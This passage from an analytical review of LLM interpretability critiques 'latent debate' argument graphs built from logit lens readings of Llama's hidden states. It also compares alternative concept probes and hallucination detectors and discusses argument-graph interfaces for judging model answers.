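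Páez holds that understanding a system means being able to use it and to predict what it would do in different circumstances. The surrogate doesn't have to share the system's structure, and he says it obviously doesn't, since the two may be different types of algorithm and may not use the same features. He also accepts that many equally accurate surrogates can exist for one model. He does require that a surrogate approximate the model's performance reasonably well, and that researchers test with users whether people understand it.

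Chen and colleagues cite Páez when they introduce structured surrogates, even though he denies the structural similarity they want. His defence of surrogates also doesn't suit latent debate very well. His toy surrogates describe a whole model and use features that users recognise, while latent debate draws a new graph for each claim and uses the model's internal states. A patient knows what cholesterol is, but few people would know what a change in the layer 16 state at a punctuation mark means. Chen and colleagues also haven't tested whether people understand the graphs. Latent debate therefore still needs either evidence of structural similarity, which Páez says surrogates don't have to provide, or the user studies he requires.

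### Several explanations for one network

Someone who measured structure might still find that several explanations fit equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough for the researchers to list the possible explanations. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, a function that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise.

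There are several ways to compute XOR. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether the first is 1 and the second is 0, or the reverse. Both methods always give the same answers, but their intermediate steps differ, so a description of how the network works should include the steps it uses.

In a network with six hidden neurons, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logical operations that fit the neurons' activity. They found about 536 ways per circuit on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations.

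They also tried the opposite approach, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could be carrying out the steps. They tested each match with interventions and counted it as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Since incompatible explanations passed this strict causal test, interventions may not always settle how a model reached its answers.

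Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first approach. Training a network on more logical functions at once reduced the number, up to four functions. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers that worked equally well.

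These networks are tiny compared with Llama, and Méloux and colleagues say their results may not carry over to large models. Later work suggests that they partly carry over. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes groups of neurons in language models from three families and tests every subset of each group on ordinary questions. Alternative explanations are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. If this also holds for whole hidden states, a graph would be least reliable as an account of the mechanism for claims the model is unsure about, which are the ones people most want explained.

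Different circuits don't always contradict each other, however. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that when Llama 2 7B reasons step by step, several interchangeable pathways write the answer in parallel. Two explanations that each describe one of these pathways can both be correct but incomplete. Explanations do conflict if they attribute different steps to the same neurons.

The five methods that tied on MuSiQue are a simple case of such a conflict. The vote weights all 186 states equally, while latent debate gives them different weights and passes their influence along a chain. Both scored 77.0 percent, so the score can't show which is the better description of Llama.

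Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more optimistic. They argue that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question, and that explanations of a network's mechanism should be causal and falsifiable. This is compatible with the results for XOR, because a clear standard can still leave several explanations that meet it equally well, though it rules out many others. Latent debate has not yet had a causal test of this kind.

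### Patching the states that the graph calls decisive

Chen and colleagues could run such a test with activation patching. For each claim, they would find the states that most affect the graph's verdict, for example by deleting arguments and recalculating. They would then replace the model's states at those positions with those from a similar claim that the model answers the other way, and record whether its answer flips. They would repeat this with random states and compare how often the answer flips.

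Claims about cities would be a good place to start. Changing the country makes a true claim false, and Llama 3.1 8B gets nearly all such claims right, so it should give opposite answers to the two claims in most pairs. In the other datasets, the model may answer True to both claims in many pairs, which would make those pairs useless. Testing 500 claims would take 10,500 patched runs (for each claim, one with the graph's top ten states and 20 with random sets of ten), plus the runs that supply the replacement states.

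A fair test would compare the states the graph picks with random states matched as closely as possible for layer and token position. The graph always gives considerable influence to the arguments near its top right corner, because every other argument acts through them. The states there are also close to the model's output, so patching them will often flip the answer whether or not the graph describes the model well. Suppose patching the graph's choices flipped 70 percent of answers, while random states from anywhere in the grid flipped 15 percent and random states from the same layers and columns flipped 65 percent. Most of the graph's advantage over the first random set would then come from where its states are located. The comparison should also include a simple rule, such as always patching the last ten states in the rightmost column.

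*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) shows why beating random choices isn't enough. In tests on five language models, removing the components that recurred in a task's circuits lowered accuracy more than removing a random set of the same size. But much the same components appeared in the circuits for unrelated tasks, so they revealed little about how the models did any one task. Similarly, if latent debate picked the same ten positions for every claim, a fixed list of those positions would predict the flips as well as each claim's own graph.

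The method of intervention can also change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* finds that setting neurons to zero leads to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs. Zeros can put a model into a condition that never occurs in normal use, so using states from a real claim is safer, but a result that held under both methods would be more convincing.

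A stricter version would use the graph to predict each result in advance. The experimenter would put the logit lens reading of the replacement state into the graph, recalculate the verdict, and only then patch the model. If the graph predicted flips more accurately than both the single top-right reading and the plain rule, its arrows would contain information about Llama that the consistency score can't capture. If it did no better, Rudin's phrase "summaries of predictions" would describe the graphs more accurately.

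The graph could correctly identify a state that the model normally uses and still predict a flip that doesn't happen, because a model with several interchangeable pathways may keep its answer when an experimenter disrupts one of them. Patching larger groups of states would help to distinguish this case from a mistake in the graph. If the graph had found one of several real pathways, the answer should start to flip once the patched group also covered the others, and this should take fewer additional states when starting from the graph's choices than from matched random ones.

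## What the symbols can express and what they leave out

Even if latent debate passed these tests, and Llama's answer flipped whenever the graph predicted it would, the graph would explain little about why Llama answered that J is the most common letter in English. It would show which hidden states mattered and which way each one pushed the answer, but not what any of them had to do with letters.

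### One direction out of 4,096

To get a cell's initial strength, Chen and colleagues compare a state's scores for True and False and ignore its scores for every other word. If d is the unembedding matrix's row for True minus its row for False, the initial strength before token weighting is

`τ = tanh(d · h / 2)`

The state h therefore affects its cell only through how far it extends along d. A space of 4,096 dimensions has 4,095 other directions at right angles to d, and a change along any of them leaves the cell's colour the same, except that the model's final normalisation can make it stronger or fainter without turning blue into red. Two states could contain different information about letters and still produce the same shade of blue.

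Most of this loss comes from keeping only two words. The full unembedding matrix turns a state into 128,000 scores, which would almost certainly be enough to work out the state's direction. Nobody can read that many scores, but each cell could show its three top-ranked words next to its colour without any training. If "E" appeared near the top at some layer while the cell leaned towards True, a reader would have a first clue about what went wrong. That clue might never appear, because early layers tend to give what look like random word fragments, and at the final colon the prompt pushes the model towards words like "True".

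The table lists some questions that people might ask about the J claim.

| Question | Can a reader answer it from the grid? |
|---|---|
| At which layers and tokens did the states lean towards True? | Yes, if the logit lens reads them correctly |
| Where did neighbouring states disagree? | Yes, with the same condition |
| Which cells does the graph's verdict depend on? | Yes, by deleting cells and recalculating |
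| Which letter does Llama normally treat as the most common? | No |
| Did Llama misread the claim, for example as one about first letters of names? | No |
| Does Llama say True to almost any claim about letters? | Not from one grid |
| What would make Llama answer False? | No, only what would make the graph answer False |
| Is the claim true? | No |

The first three questions mostly interest researchers, who can use a map of where the readings changed to choose which states to patch. Someone deciding whether to trust Llama about English spelling needs answers to the later questions, but a blue cell could equally come from a stored fact, a misreading or a habit of saying True.

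### Attack and support are only names

In a standard QBAF, strengths are never negative, so the label on an arrow has to supply the minus sign. Naudot and colleagues write the usual sum as

`E = v₁s₁ + v₂s₂ + ...`

where s is the strength of an incoming argument and v is 1 for a supporter and −1 for an attacker. A supporter with strength 0.6 and an attacker with strength 0.35 give a total of 0.25. If someone relabels the attacker as a supporter, the total becomes 0.95.

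In latent debate, each strength already has a sign, so the sum doesn't need the labels on the arrows. In the football example, 0.6 and −0.35 add up to 0.25 whatever the labels are. Erasing all 185 labels from a graph of 186 arguments would not change any strength or the verdict. A reader could restore the labels by checking which neighbouring cells have the same colour, so they add no information beyond the colours.

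The labels can also mislead. Chen and colleagues say monotonicity means that attackers weaken an argument and supporters strengthen it. But if an argument with a strength of 0.9 attacks one that starts at −0.1, the attacked argument moves to about 0.69, almost seven times as far from zero. They prove the property for the total E, without reference to the labels.

In an ordinary debate, an attack gives a reason why another argument fails. For example, a forecast of dry weather undermines a worry about rain because of what the two statements mean. An attack between two hidden states is only a difference in sign. The number of attack arrows may still be a useful measure of disagreement, but it is just the number of neighbouring cells with opposite signs, which can be described without argumentation theory.

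### How far the monotonicity guarantee reaches

Monotonicity guarantees that moving one cell towards True never moves the graph's verdict towards False, as long as the other cells keep their initial strengths. This condition holds when someone edits a cell on the drawing, but not when someone changes the language model. If an experimenter pushes Llama's layer 12 state at the final colon towards True, the 20 layers above it compute new states from the changed one, and some of these may lean further towards False than before. The guarantee therefore doesn't predict Llama's new answer, or even the verdict of a graph drawn from the new run.

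The guarantee also limits what the graph can express. Take the claim "The city of Zhangzhou is not in China", and suppose that a middle-layer state leans towards True because the model has retrieved the fact that Zhangzhou is in China. Later layers might combine this fact with "not" and reach the answer False. An accurate graph would then need an arrow that makes a lean towards True count as a reason for False. The update rule doesn't allow such an arrow, so the graph has to treat the state as evidence for the claim. Nobody has shown that Llama handles negation this way, but if it does, a monotone graph can match its answer only by misdescribing how the model reached it.

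An edit to the graph doesn't correspond to any particular edit to the model either. If a user changes a cell from 0.3 to −0.3, countless hidden states would give the new reading, because 4,095 directions remain free. The user would have to choose one of these states, insert it and run the rest of the model. In an argumentative LLM, by contrast, a user who contests a score changes the system's decision.

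### Claims that are either true or false

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only binary decisions. They turned even open questions into claims by attaching an answer. One of their TriviaQA examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. When a dataset had no ready-made wrong answers, they picked another answer from it at random. This can make a false claim very easy to recognise, for example if the question about a musical is paired with the name of a river.

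Converting an open question into a claim also changes which decision is explained. A model can accept "Sunset Boulevard" when someone offers it as the answer and still write "Cats" when asked the open question. A user who received "Cats" wants to know why the model wrote it, but the grid for the converted claim concerns the model's decision to accept "Sunset Boulevard".

A multiple-choice question would need more than a longer list of words, because the present scale, 2p − 1, doesn't suit four options. An undecided state would give each option a probability of 0.25, which the scale would turn into −0.5, counting heavily against all four. Comparing the options in pairs, with a graph for each pair, would avoid this, but the graphs can contradict each other. For example, three states in a chain, all with the firmest possible readings and full token weights, could rank the options A, B, C, then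 B, C, A, and then C, A, B. Under the update rule, A beats B, B beats C, and C narrowly beats A.

A safer method would compute one final strength per option, on a scale where 0.25 is neutral, and choose the highest. Yin and colleagues have worked out how to explain such a choice in a QBAF. They argue that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?", so an explanation should show what separates the two. In their animal example, deleting "has stripes" would lower the zebra's strength by 0.125 and raise the horse's by 0.25, so having stripes contributes 0.375 to the zebra's lead. Eating plants supports both animals, but by the same measure it slightly reduces the zebra's lead.

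An argument's contribution to A's lead over C equals its contribution to A's lead over B plus its contribution to B's lead over C, so with ten options, nine calculations per argument give all 45 comparisons. Applying this approach to latent debate would produce a list of cells that favoured one option over another, which would extend the method's scope without adding any content to the cells.

Free text is harder to explain because a reply of 100 tokens involves 100 choices among 128,000 tokens, and many of those choices concern only wording. "Zhangzhou lies in Fujian" and "Zhangzhou is in Fujian" make the same claim, so a graph comparing "lies" with "is" would explain nothing of interest. Someone would first have to group continuations by meaning, which probably takes another language model. One could instead split a finished reply into claims and ask the model whether each is true, but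 the grids would then describe how the model judged its reply rather than how it wrote it.

### Named concepts and written rules

Other researchers have tried to give the symbols more content. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, use a sparse autoencoder, which splits a hidden state into simpler features. They find the features that are most active at words about bridges, for instance, and set a threshold above which the concept "bridge" counts as present. A user then writes rules such as

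`Bridge AND San Francisco AND USA → Golden Gate Bridge`

and a program applies them until nothing new follows. Rules can also use "or" and "not". Anyone familiar with San Francisco can see that this rule would also apply to the Bay Bridge, and can correct it. A blue cell contains nothing that a person could correct in this way.

The method needs a good deal of training and preparation. For Llama 3.1 8B, Helff and colleagues used an existing autoencoder with about 262,000 features, attached to layer 23. Each feature takes 4,096 weights to detect and another 4,096 to write back, so the autoencoder has about 2.1 billion weights for one layer of an 8-billion-weight model. The researchers also needed labelled examples to match features to concepts, and for some tasks they hand-picked the directions that push the model towards True or False.

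ActivationReasoning was tested mainly on whether its final answers were correct. One benchmark, PrOntoQA, consists of reasoning problems about invented creatures. In one example, Alex is a lempus, every lempus is a vumpus, and a chain of similar rules leads to zumpuses, which are not fast. The question is whether Alex is fast. On five-step problems, Llama alone was right 50.3 percent of the time, no better than guessing, while Llama with ActivationReasoning was right 95.3 percent of the time.

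But the researchers had translated the text into rules and given them to the program, which worked out the answer and then steered Llama towards it. When they gave the same rules as text to a version of Llama trained to follow instructions, it did no better than guessing. The result shows that the system can recognise the concepts in a question and control the answer, but not how Llama reasons. The system's answers can match the unmodified Llama's on at most 55 percent of the problems, because both can be right on at most 50.3 percent and both wrong on at most 4.7 percent. The system is meant to improve Llama's answers, so this mismatch isn't a failure, but the system's derivations can't explain the original answers.

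Even these readable rules can leave out part of the process. In another test, the system had to identify a country from the colours of a train's cars. The printed rules for Italy, Hungary and Bulgaria all join red, white and green with "and", which ignores order. With Llama 3.1 8B, the system still identified all three countries correctly every time, so it must also use the order of the cars.

The concepts a user can name also depend on the autoencoder. Helff and colleagues tried to detect 14 kinds of unsafe text. Their best version averaged 83 percent, where guessing would score 50, but only 62 percent for misinformation. They think the autoencoder has no features that correspond closely to that category.

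### Concepts and the links between them

Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, try to read which concepts a state contains and which belong together. They give each concept a random list of 4,096 entries, all 1 or −1. To link two concepts, they multiply the lists entry by entry, and multiplying by one of the lists again recovers the other. With lists of only four entries, the steps look like this:

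`mexico = (1, −1, −1, 1)`

`peso = (1, 1, −1, −1)`

`mexico × peso = (1, −1, 1, −1)`

`(mexico × peso) × mexico = (1, 1, −1, −1) = peso`

Adding several linked pairs and keeping only the signs combines them into one list. A researcher can multiply this list by "mexico" and look for the concept most similar to the result. Random lists of this length are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the other pairs add only a little noise.

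Language models don't store concepts in this format, so the researchers trained a translator with 55 to 71 million parameters for each model. They drew the training data from about 114,000 analogies and chose the vocabulary of 2,996 concepts in advance. The second half of the model's layers at the last token is compressed into a single vector before the translator interprets it, so the output can show what is in the model's state but not which layer it came from. Latent debate identifies the layer and token but not the content.

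The researchers tested the probe on sentences like "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Averaged over six models, it ranked the missing concept first in 83 percent of cases. It found no concept in 12 percent, compared with nearly 30 percent for the logit lens. For almost half of the analogies, the right word was not among the top five predictions of Llama 4 Scout, the largest model. In 70 percent of those cases, the probe still found both the missing concept and the concept it belonged with.

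This could mean that Llama 4 knew the answer but failed to output it, or that the translator added "peso" itself. The test analogies used the same word pairs as the training data in a different sentence pattern, so the translator may have learned that Mexico goes with peso. The researchers' two checks, one with scrambled hidden states and one with unrelated concepts, would not catch this. A stricter test would leave some pairs out of the training data while keeping each word in other pairs.

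Bronzini and colleagues also trained a version of the probe for questions about Wikipedia passages. When asked what laboratories try to produce hydrogen from, Llama 3.1 8B answered "water and heat" instead of "solar energy and water". The probe found "hydrogen" before Llama wrote its answer but not afterwards. They suggest that Llama's wrong answers may come from losing focus on the question. This explanation would help someone puzzled by a wrong answer much more than a column of red cells would, but the evidence for it is weak. The correlation between the quality of an answer and the share of question-related concepts found afterwards was only 0.2. The main version of the probe translates in only one direction, so they couldn't use it to put "hydrogen" back and see whether the answer improved.

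### Do simplicity, expressiveness and fidelity trade off?

It seems that an explanation can't be simple, rich in content and true to the model all at once, partly because a single number between −1 and 1 can't identify a letter. The results of these three methods also fit the idea that content requires training. Latent debate trains no values and gives only a lean toward one answer, while the other two give concepts but use millions or billions of trained values. However, the logit lens found at least one relevant concept in about 70 percent of Bronzini and colleagues' analogies without any training.

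There is less evidence that simplicity reduces fidelity. Latent debate's sparse layout matched the models' answers better than denser layouts did, and for two of the three main models, a single reading matched the answers even better.

It is unknown whether including more content makes an explanation less faithful to the model, because each group measured something different. Chen and colleagues counted matching verdicts, Helff and colleagues mainly counted correct answers, and Bronzini and colleagues counted recovered concepts. Nobody has compared the three methods on the same model and the same claims.

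*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) offers some evidence that a symbolic explanation can have content and also be faithful to the network. Its experiments replaced the whole process that generates a network's internal representations with an equation that builds a symbolic structure. The networks' behaviour stayed largely the same, in small networks that manipulate lists and in language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language. Targeted changes to the symbols also changed a language model's behaviour. Replacing the representations is a harder test than matching verdicts, because the rest of the network has to run on what the symbols contain.

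A similar replacement could measure how much information latent debate leaves out. An experimenter would average the hidden states for a layer and token over many claims, adjust that average along d until it gave the same reading as the original state, and substitute the result for the original. The new state would contain only what the cell shows about this claim. If Llama's verdicts on a balanced set of claims stayed the same, the missing information would matter little to them at that layer and token. Most verdicts would probably stay the same in the last few layers at the final colon. Many would probably change in the middle layers, where the model may still be working out which city and country the claim names. The share that changed would show how much of the information Llama uses is missing from the grid.

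## Can internal disagreement reveal wrong answers?

An explanation that captures only part of how a model works may still be useful. For example, a coloured grid might help detect a wrong answer without explaining why Llama 3.1 8B gave it. Chen and colleagues tested this by using features of latent debate's graphs to detect Llama's wrong answers. These features could work even if the graphs' arrows look nothing like the connections inside Llama.

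### Fifteen numbers per claim

The detector divides each graph into lower, middle and upper layers. In each band, it uses five features: the number of attack arrows, the mean and variance of the initial strengths, and the mean and variance of the final strengths. The initial strengths are the logit lens readings, and the update rule computes the final strengths from them. Variance measures how widely the strengths spread. Four readings of 0.8 have a variance of 0, while two of 0.8 and two of −0.8 have a variance of 0.64.

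This gives 15 numbers per claim. A classifier called XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, learns which combinations of these numbers go with wrong answers. It trains on half of each dataset's 500 claims, so someone has to know which of those 250 answers were right.

Across six datasets, the detector averaged an AUROC of 0.82, the same as SAPLMA, the probe that reads a whole hidden state. Two methods that repeat the question and check whether the answers vary did much worse. Semantic entropy averaged 0.65, and a test modelled on SelfCheckGPT averaged 0.59.

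To see what 0.82 means in practice, suppose Llama gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and the detector's scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold that catches 160 of the wrong answers would also flag about 260 right ones. The flags could help someone decide which answers to check first, but most of the flagged answers would be correct.

True/False questions put the repeated-answer methods at a disadvantage. Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. A model guessing at an open question might name ten different musicals, but on a True/False question it has only two possible answers.

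The SelfCheckGPT-style test may also have done worse because of how it was set up. In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues drew ten answers at a temperature of 2, which makes unlikely tokens far more likely, and counted every answer that didn't start with "True" as False. Suppose True has a probability of 87 percent, False has 12 percent, and 100,000 other tokens share the remaining 1 percent. At a temperature of 2, True would come up only about 3 percent of the time, unless the sampler considered only the most likely tokens.

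Chen and colleagues also report that their detector clearly beats one that uses only the top right argument. Their detector averages 0.79 in that comparison instead of 0.82, so a lead of two or three points over another method is weak evidence that their detector is better.

### The same average from different scores

The first version of the paper also reported an average of 0.82, but it used a small neural network as the classifier and trained it on 80 percent of the claims. The individual scores were very different, as the table shows for four datasets. The revision's scores come from an experiment on removing layers, before any layers were removed. The last column is for a detector trained only on common-sense claims.

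| Dataset | First version | Revision | Revision, trained on common-sense claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense claims | 0.93 | 0.82 | not applicable |
| Counterfactual claims | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The first version used 100 test claims per dataset and the revision used 250, so sampling error is roughly 0.03 to 0.04 for a typical score. That is too small to explain the fall from 0.95 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA. The 0.95 was already surprising, since none of the five features alone scored above 0.52 on that dataset.

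The last column contains the best evidence that the detector is useful. After training on common-sense claims, it averaged 0.75 on five other datasets, compared with 0.69 for SAPLMA. It led by 13 points on counterfactual claims, 9 on TriviaQA and 5 on claims about companies. The two scored about the same on MuSiQue, and both were close to chance on TruthfulQA.

A classifier that uses fifteen summary numbers has less opportunity to learn the quirks of one dataset than one that uses the 4,096 numbers in a hidden state. But 250 training examples may still be too few. The detector did better on counterfactual claims after training on common-sense claims than after training on counterfactual ones.

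Some of the success may come from how the researchers made the false claims. Llama's tied consistency scores suggest that it answers True to nearly everything. If so, its errors are mostly false claims it accepted, and detecting them means telling false claims from true ones. That may be easy on TriviaQA if the false claims pair questions with random answers. TruthfulQA's false claims are more believable, and the detector did poorly on them. Replacing TriviaQA's random answers with plausible ones, such as another Lloyd Webber musical, would show how much of the 0.93 depends on obvious mismatches.

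### What the argument graph adds

The best single feature in the revision is the variance of the initial strengths, which averages 0.77. No feature that depends on the graph does as well, and the number of attack arrows reaches only 0.58. On TriviaQA and MuSiQue, the variance of the initial strengths matches the full detector. Computing it requires only the logit lens readings, not the arrows or the update rule. It also needs almost no training, since a user only has to know whether high or low variance suggests a wrong answer.

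The full detector's extra 0.05 is useful. In the example with 1,000 answers, a detector with an AUROC of 0.77 would flag about 335 right answers, instead of 260, to catch the same 160 wrong ones. But the extra performance may not come from the graph, because the full detector also uses the mean of the raw readings and can treat the three bands of layers separately. A fair comparison would be to train the same classifier first on the six numbers that describe the raw readings, and then on all fifteen. If both versions scored about 0.82, the arguments would add nothing to detection.

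Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement. Readings of 0, 0, 0.8 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.16, although none of them favours False. Readings of 0.1, −0.1, 0.1 and −0.1 switch between True and False three times, but their variance is only 0.01. A high variance could therefore mean that Llama's states conflict, or that their readings moved from neutral to strongly favouring one answer.

### The leading feature changed

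In December 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that the number of attacks was the most influential predictor of a wrong answer. They took this as support for their hypothesis that more internal debate goes with a higher risk of hallucination. They also found that features of the final strengths mattered more than features of the initial strengths, and concluded that the raw readings had limited predictive power compared with the strengths the graph computed from them. In the revised paper, the most influential feature is the variance of the initial strengths in the middle layers, which is a property of the raw readings.

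Both rankings come from SHAP, a method that divides a classifier's prediction among its inputs. SHAP describes the classifier, which changed from a neural network to decision trees. When two features contain similar information, one classifier may rely on the first and another on the second, even if Llama hasn't changed. The rankings also use the average size of each feature's effect and ignore its direction, so they cannot show whether a high variance makes the detector more or less likely to flag an answer.

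The first version already had evidence against a simple link between attacks and errors. Used alone, the attack count was the weakest of the five features, averaging 0.55 overall but only 0.42 on common-sense claims and 0.40 on MuSiQue. If the researchers used the raw count as the score, wrong answers in those two datasets tended to have fewer attacks than right ones. Chen and colleagues also rejected logistic regression because it cannot capture U-shaped effects. If attacks have such an effect, more disagreement means a lower risk of error over part of the range.

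The attack count may have helped the first detector, because a feature that is weak alone can still be useful in combination with others. But someone looking at a single grid can't combine the features by eye, so many boundaries between red and blue are not a reliable sign that the answer is wrong.

The revision also describes debate patterns as correlated with hallucinations, whereas a heading in the first version was "What Debate Patterns Cause Hallucinations?" The weaker wording is right, because the researchers never changed the amount of disagreement inside Llama to see whether Llama made more mistakes. The finding that the middle layers matter most held up better, since it appeared in both versions.

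### Detection without arguments

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) detected wrong answers from logit lens readings without building a graph. They studied six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters on TriviaQA and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The models wrote their own answers to the TriviaQA questions, which is closer to ordinary use than judging ready-made claims. At each layer, the researchers recorded features such as the rank of the token the model eventually chose and the entropy of the predictions.

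Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

`H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...)`

When True and False are the only options, an even split has an entropy of 0.69 and an 88 to 12 percent split has 0.37. Over the full vocabulary, entropy can also rise because the state assigns probability to many other words, which latent debate leaves out.

A classifier trained on these features had an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85 on TriviaQA and between 0.71 and 0.94 on MMLU. Entropy in the final layer was among the most important features, but a classifier that used only the earlier layers did better than one that used only the final layer. The earlier readings therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the model's last prediction. The tuned lens did about as well as the logit lens here, but in latent debate it made detection much worse.

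Liu and colleagues also asked each model how confident it was, a simple baseline that any method using internal states should beat. When Llama 3 8B rated its own TriviaQA answers, the ratings scored 0.78, almost the same as the 0.79 from readings of its internal states. On MMLU, the ratings scored only 0.59, compared with 0.80.

In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing disagreement itself. They measured entropy at three places in every layer: the attention output, the multilayer perceptron's output, and the hidden state after the layer adds both. This gives 96 numbers for Llama 3 8B. Their detector scored between 0.89 and 0.94 on four datasets with this model, while SAPLMA scored between 0.70 and 0.78.

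They then added a measure of how much the attention output and the perceptron's output disagreed about the next token. It improved the AUROC by 0.001 on average and by no more than 0.006 in any test, so measuring disagreement added almost nothing once they knew how uncertain each part was. Latent debate compares different layers and tokens, so its kind of disagreement might still add something. But Yang and colleagues also found that entropy captured much of the same signal as features that contrast one layer's predictions with another's.

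Their high scores may not carry over to a model's own mistakes. In at least some of the data, the wrong answers were supplied to the model rather than generated by it. High entropy could then mean that the model would have written something else, which isn't the case when it confidently generates a wrong answer itself.

### Error or only uncertainty?

A model's certainty does not always match its accuracy. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines confident mistakes separately. Its example is the prompt "Barack Obama was born in the city of", which a model may complete with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in its training data. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied. The model uses a learned association in both cases, so its internal states may look alike.

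To find such errors, the researchers blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the predictions changed. They classed an error as associated with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

| Method, with Llama 3 8B | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
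|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's state | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The answer's probability detected associated errors no better than guessing. Some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers defined them, since both depend heavily on the subject's name. But Cheang and colleagues also disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, which they had not used to sort the answers, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

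Associated errors make up about 1 percent of errors on obscure subjects and nearly 30 percent of errors on the most popular ones. A detector could therefore do well on a test full of obscure facts but miss many of the mistakes that people encounter when they ask about famous people and places.

Latent debate probably has the same weakness. If Llama strongly associates Obama with Chicago, the claim that he was born there could produce a grid that is almost entirely blue. The detector's low score on TruthfulQA fits this explanation, because common misconceptions are likely to be strong associations in the training data. Chen and colleagues don't report scores for the two kinds of error separately, so the explanation remains untested.

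*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives another reason to separate the cases. Its experiments suggest that the internal signs of a true answer depend mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer when the model has the relevant knowledge, and more on patterns in the answer itself when it doesn't. A detector trained on one mixture of known and unknown facts could therefore do worse on a different mixture.

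To test whether internal disagreement provides information beyond uncertainty, one could compare only answers that Llama gave with nearly the same confidence, for instance between 95 and 99 percent. Confidence could hardly distinguish right from wrong answers within that range. If latent debate's features still could, they would be measuring something the final probability leaves out.

Consulting a second model may help more than examining the first more closely. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied errors that a model repeated in all 15 further attempts at a question. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored 0.52 on these errors, compared with 0.92 on errors that varied. This low score is almost inevitable, because identical answers give the method no variation to measure. The score of a probe trained on Llama's hidden states also fell, from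 0.93 on varying errors to 0.79 on repeated ones. Larger models made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones.

Different models seldom repeat the same mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions that Qwen2.5 14B consistently got wrong. Tan and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.1 8B's answers to Qwen2.5 14B and combined a probe on Qwen's internal states with the one on Llama's. The score for detecting repeated errors rose from 0.79 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.79 to 0.87 on a set of science questions.

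The benefit came partly from the second model's greater knowledge. When Qwen2.5 72B checked the answers of Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions, the best combination gave no weight to the smaller model's states.

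## Do graphs of a model's reasons help people judge its answers?

When a detector flags an answer as doubtful, a person still has to decide whether to believe the answer. Several research groups hope to make that decision easier by drawing the model's reasons as a graph, with a statement in each box and arrows for support and objection. Because the boxes contain words, they can give a reader much more information than a red or blue cell can. But the graphs show the reasons a model has written down, not its hidden states, so they are only as faithful as those written reasons.

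A graph may help readers judge an argument because it shows which conclusion rests on which premise, while a paragraph puts statements in a single order and leaves readers to work this out. Someone who doubts a premise can follow its arrows to see which conclusions depend on it. But a neat layout may also make a bad argument look sound, because an arrow looks the same whether or not the inference it stands for is valid.

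A graph could succeed or fail on each of four measures: whether people like it, read it quickly, use it to find the model's errors, and use it to rely on the model only when the model is right. Researchers call the last one trust calibration. Finding errors doesn't guarantee it, because someone who rejects every answer catches every error but also rejects the correct answers.

### What makes a graph readable

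For *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) first asked 10 people what they wanted from a graph of a model's reasons. The participants were researchers, graduate students and a software engineer, who all used language models daily. Each worked through two common-sense questions, read an explanation first as text and then as a graph, and sketched improvements.

Many boxes held whole sentences, so participants felt they were rereading the text. They also found the lines confusing and the graphs too large. One suggested a limit of three or four layers with three to five boxes in each. Participants wanted the graph to rule out wrong options and compare the remaining ones, as they would themselves. For a question about checked baggage, one participant sketched "airport" on one branch and rejected options such as "garbage" on another.

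Wang and colleagues then built Graphionale, which uses GPT-5.4 to write an argument for an answer and turn that argument into a graph. Each box in the graph shortens a statement to a few words, such as "5am-6am", "walking toward" and "Statue of Liberty", and shows the full sentence when the user points at it. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection, and users can collapse branches.

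Earlier experiments suggest that labelling the arrows is worthwhile. In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017), participants described how the statements in a dialogue were connected. They had little trouble recognising which statements were related, but more trouble deciding the type of link. Every participant whose graph didn't match the intended one, even under a lenient comparison, had missed at least one of three attacks. Labelled arrows spare readers this work, but readers may also be slow to notice when a language model mislabels one.

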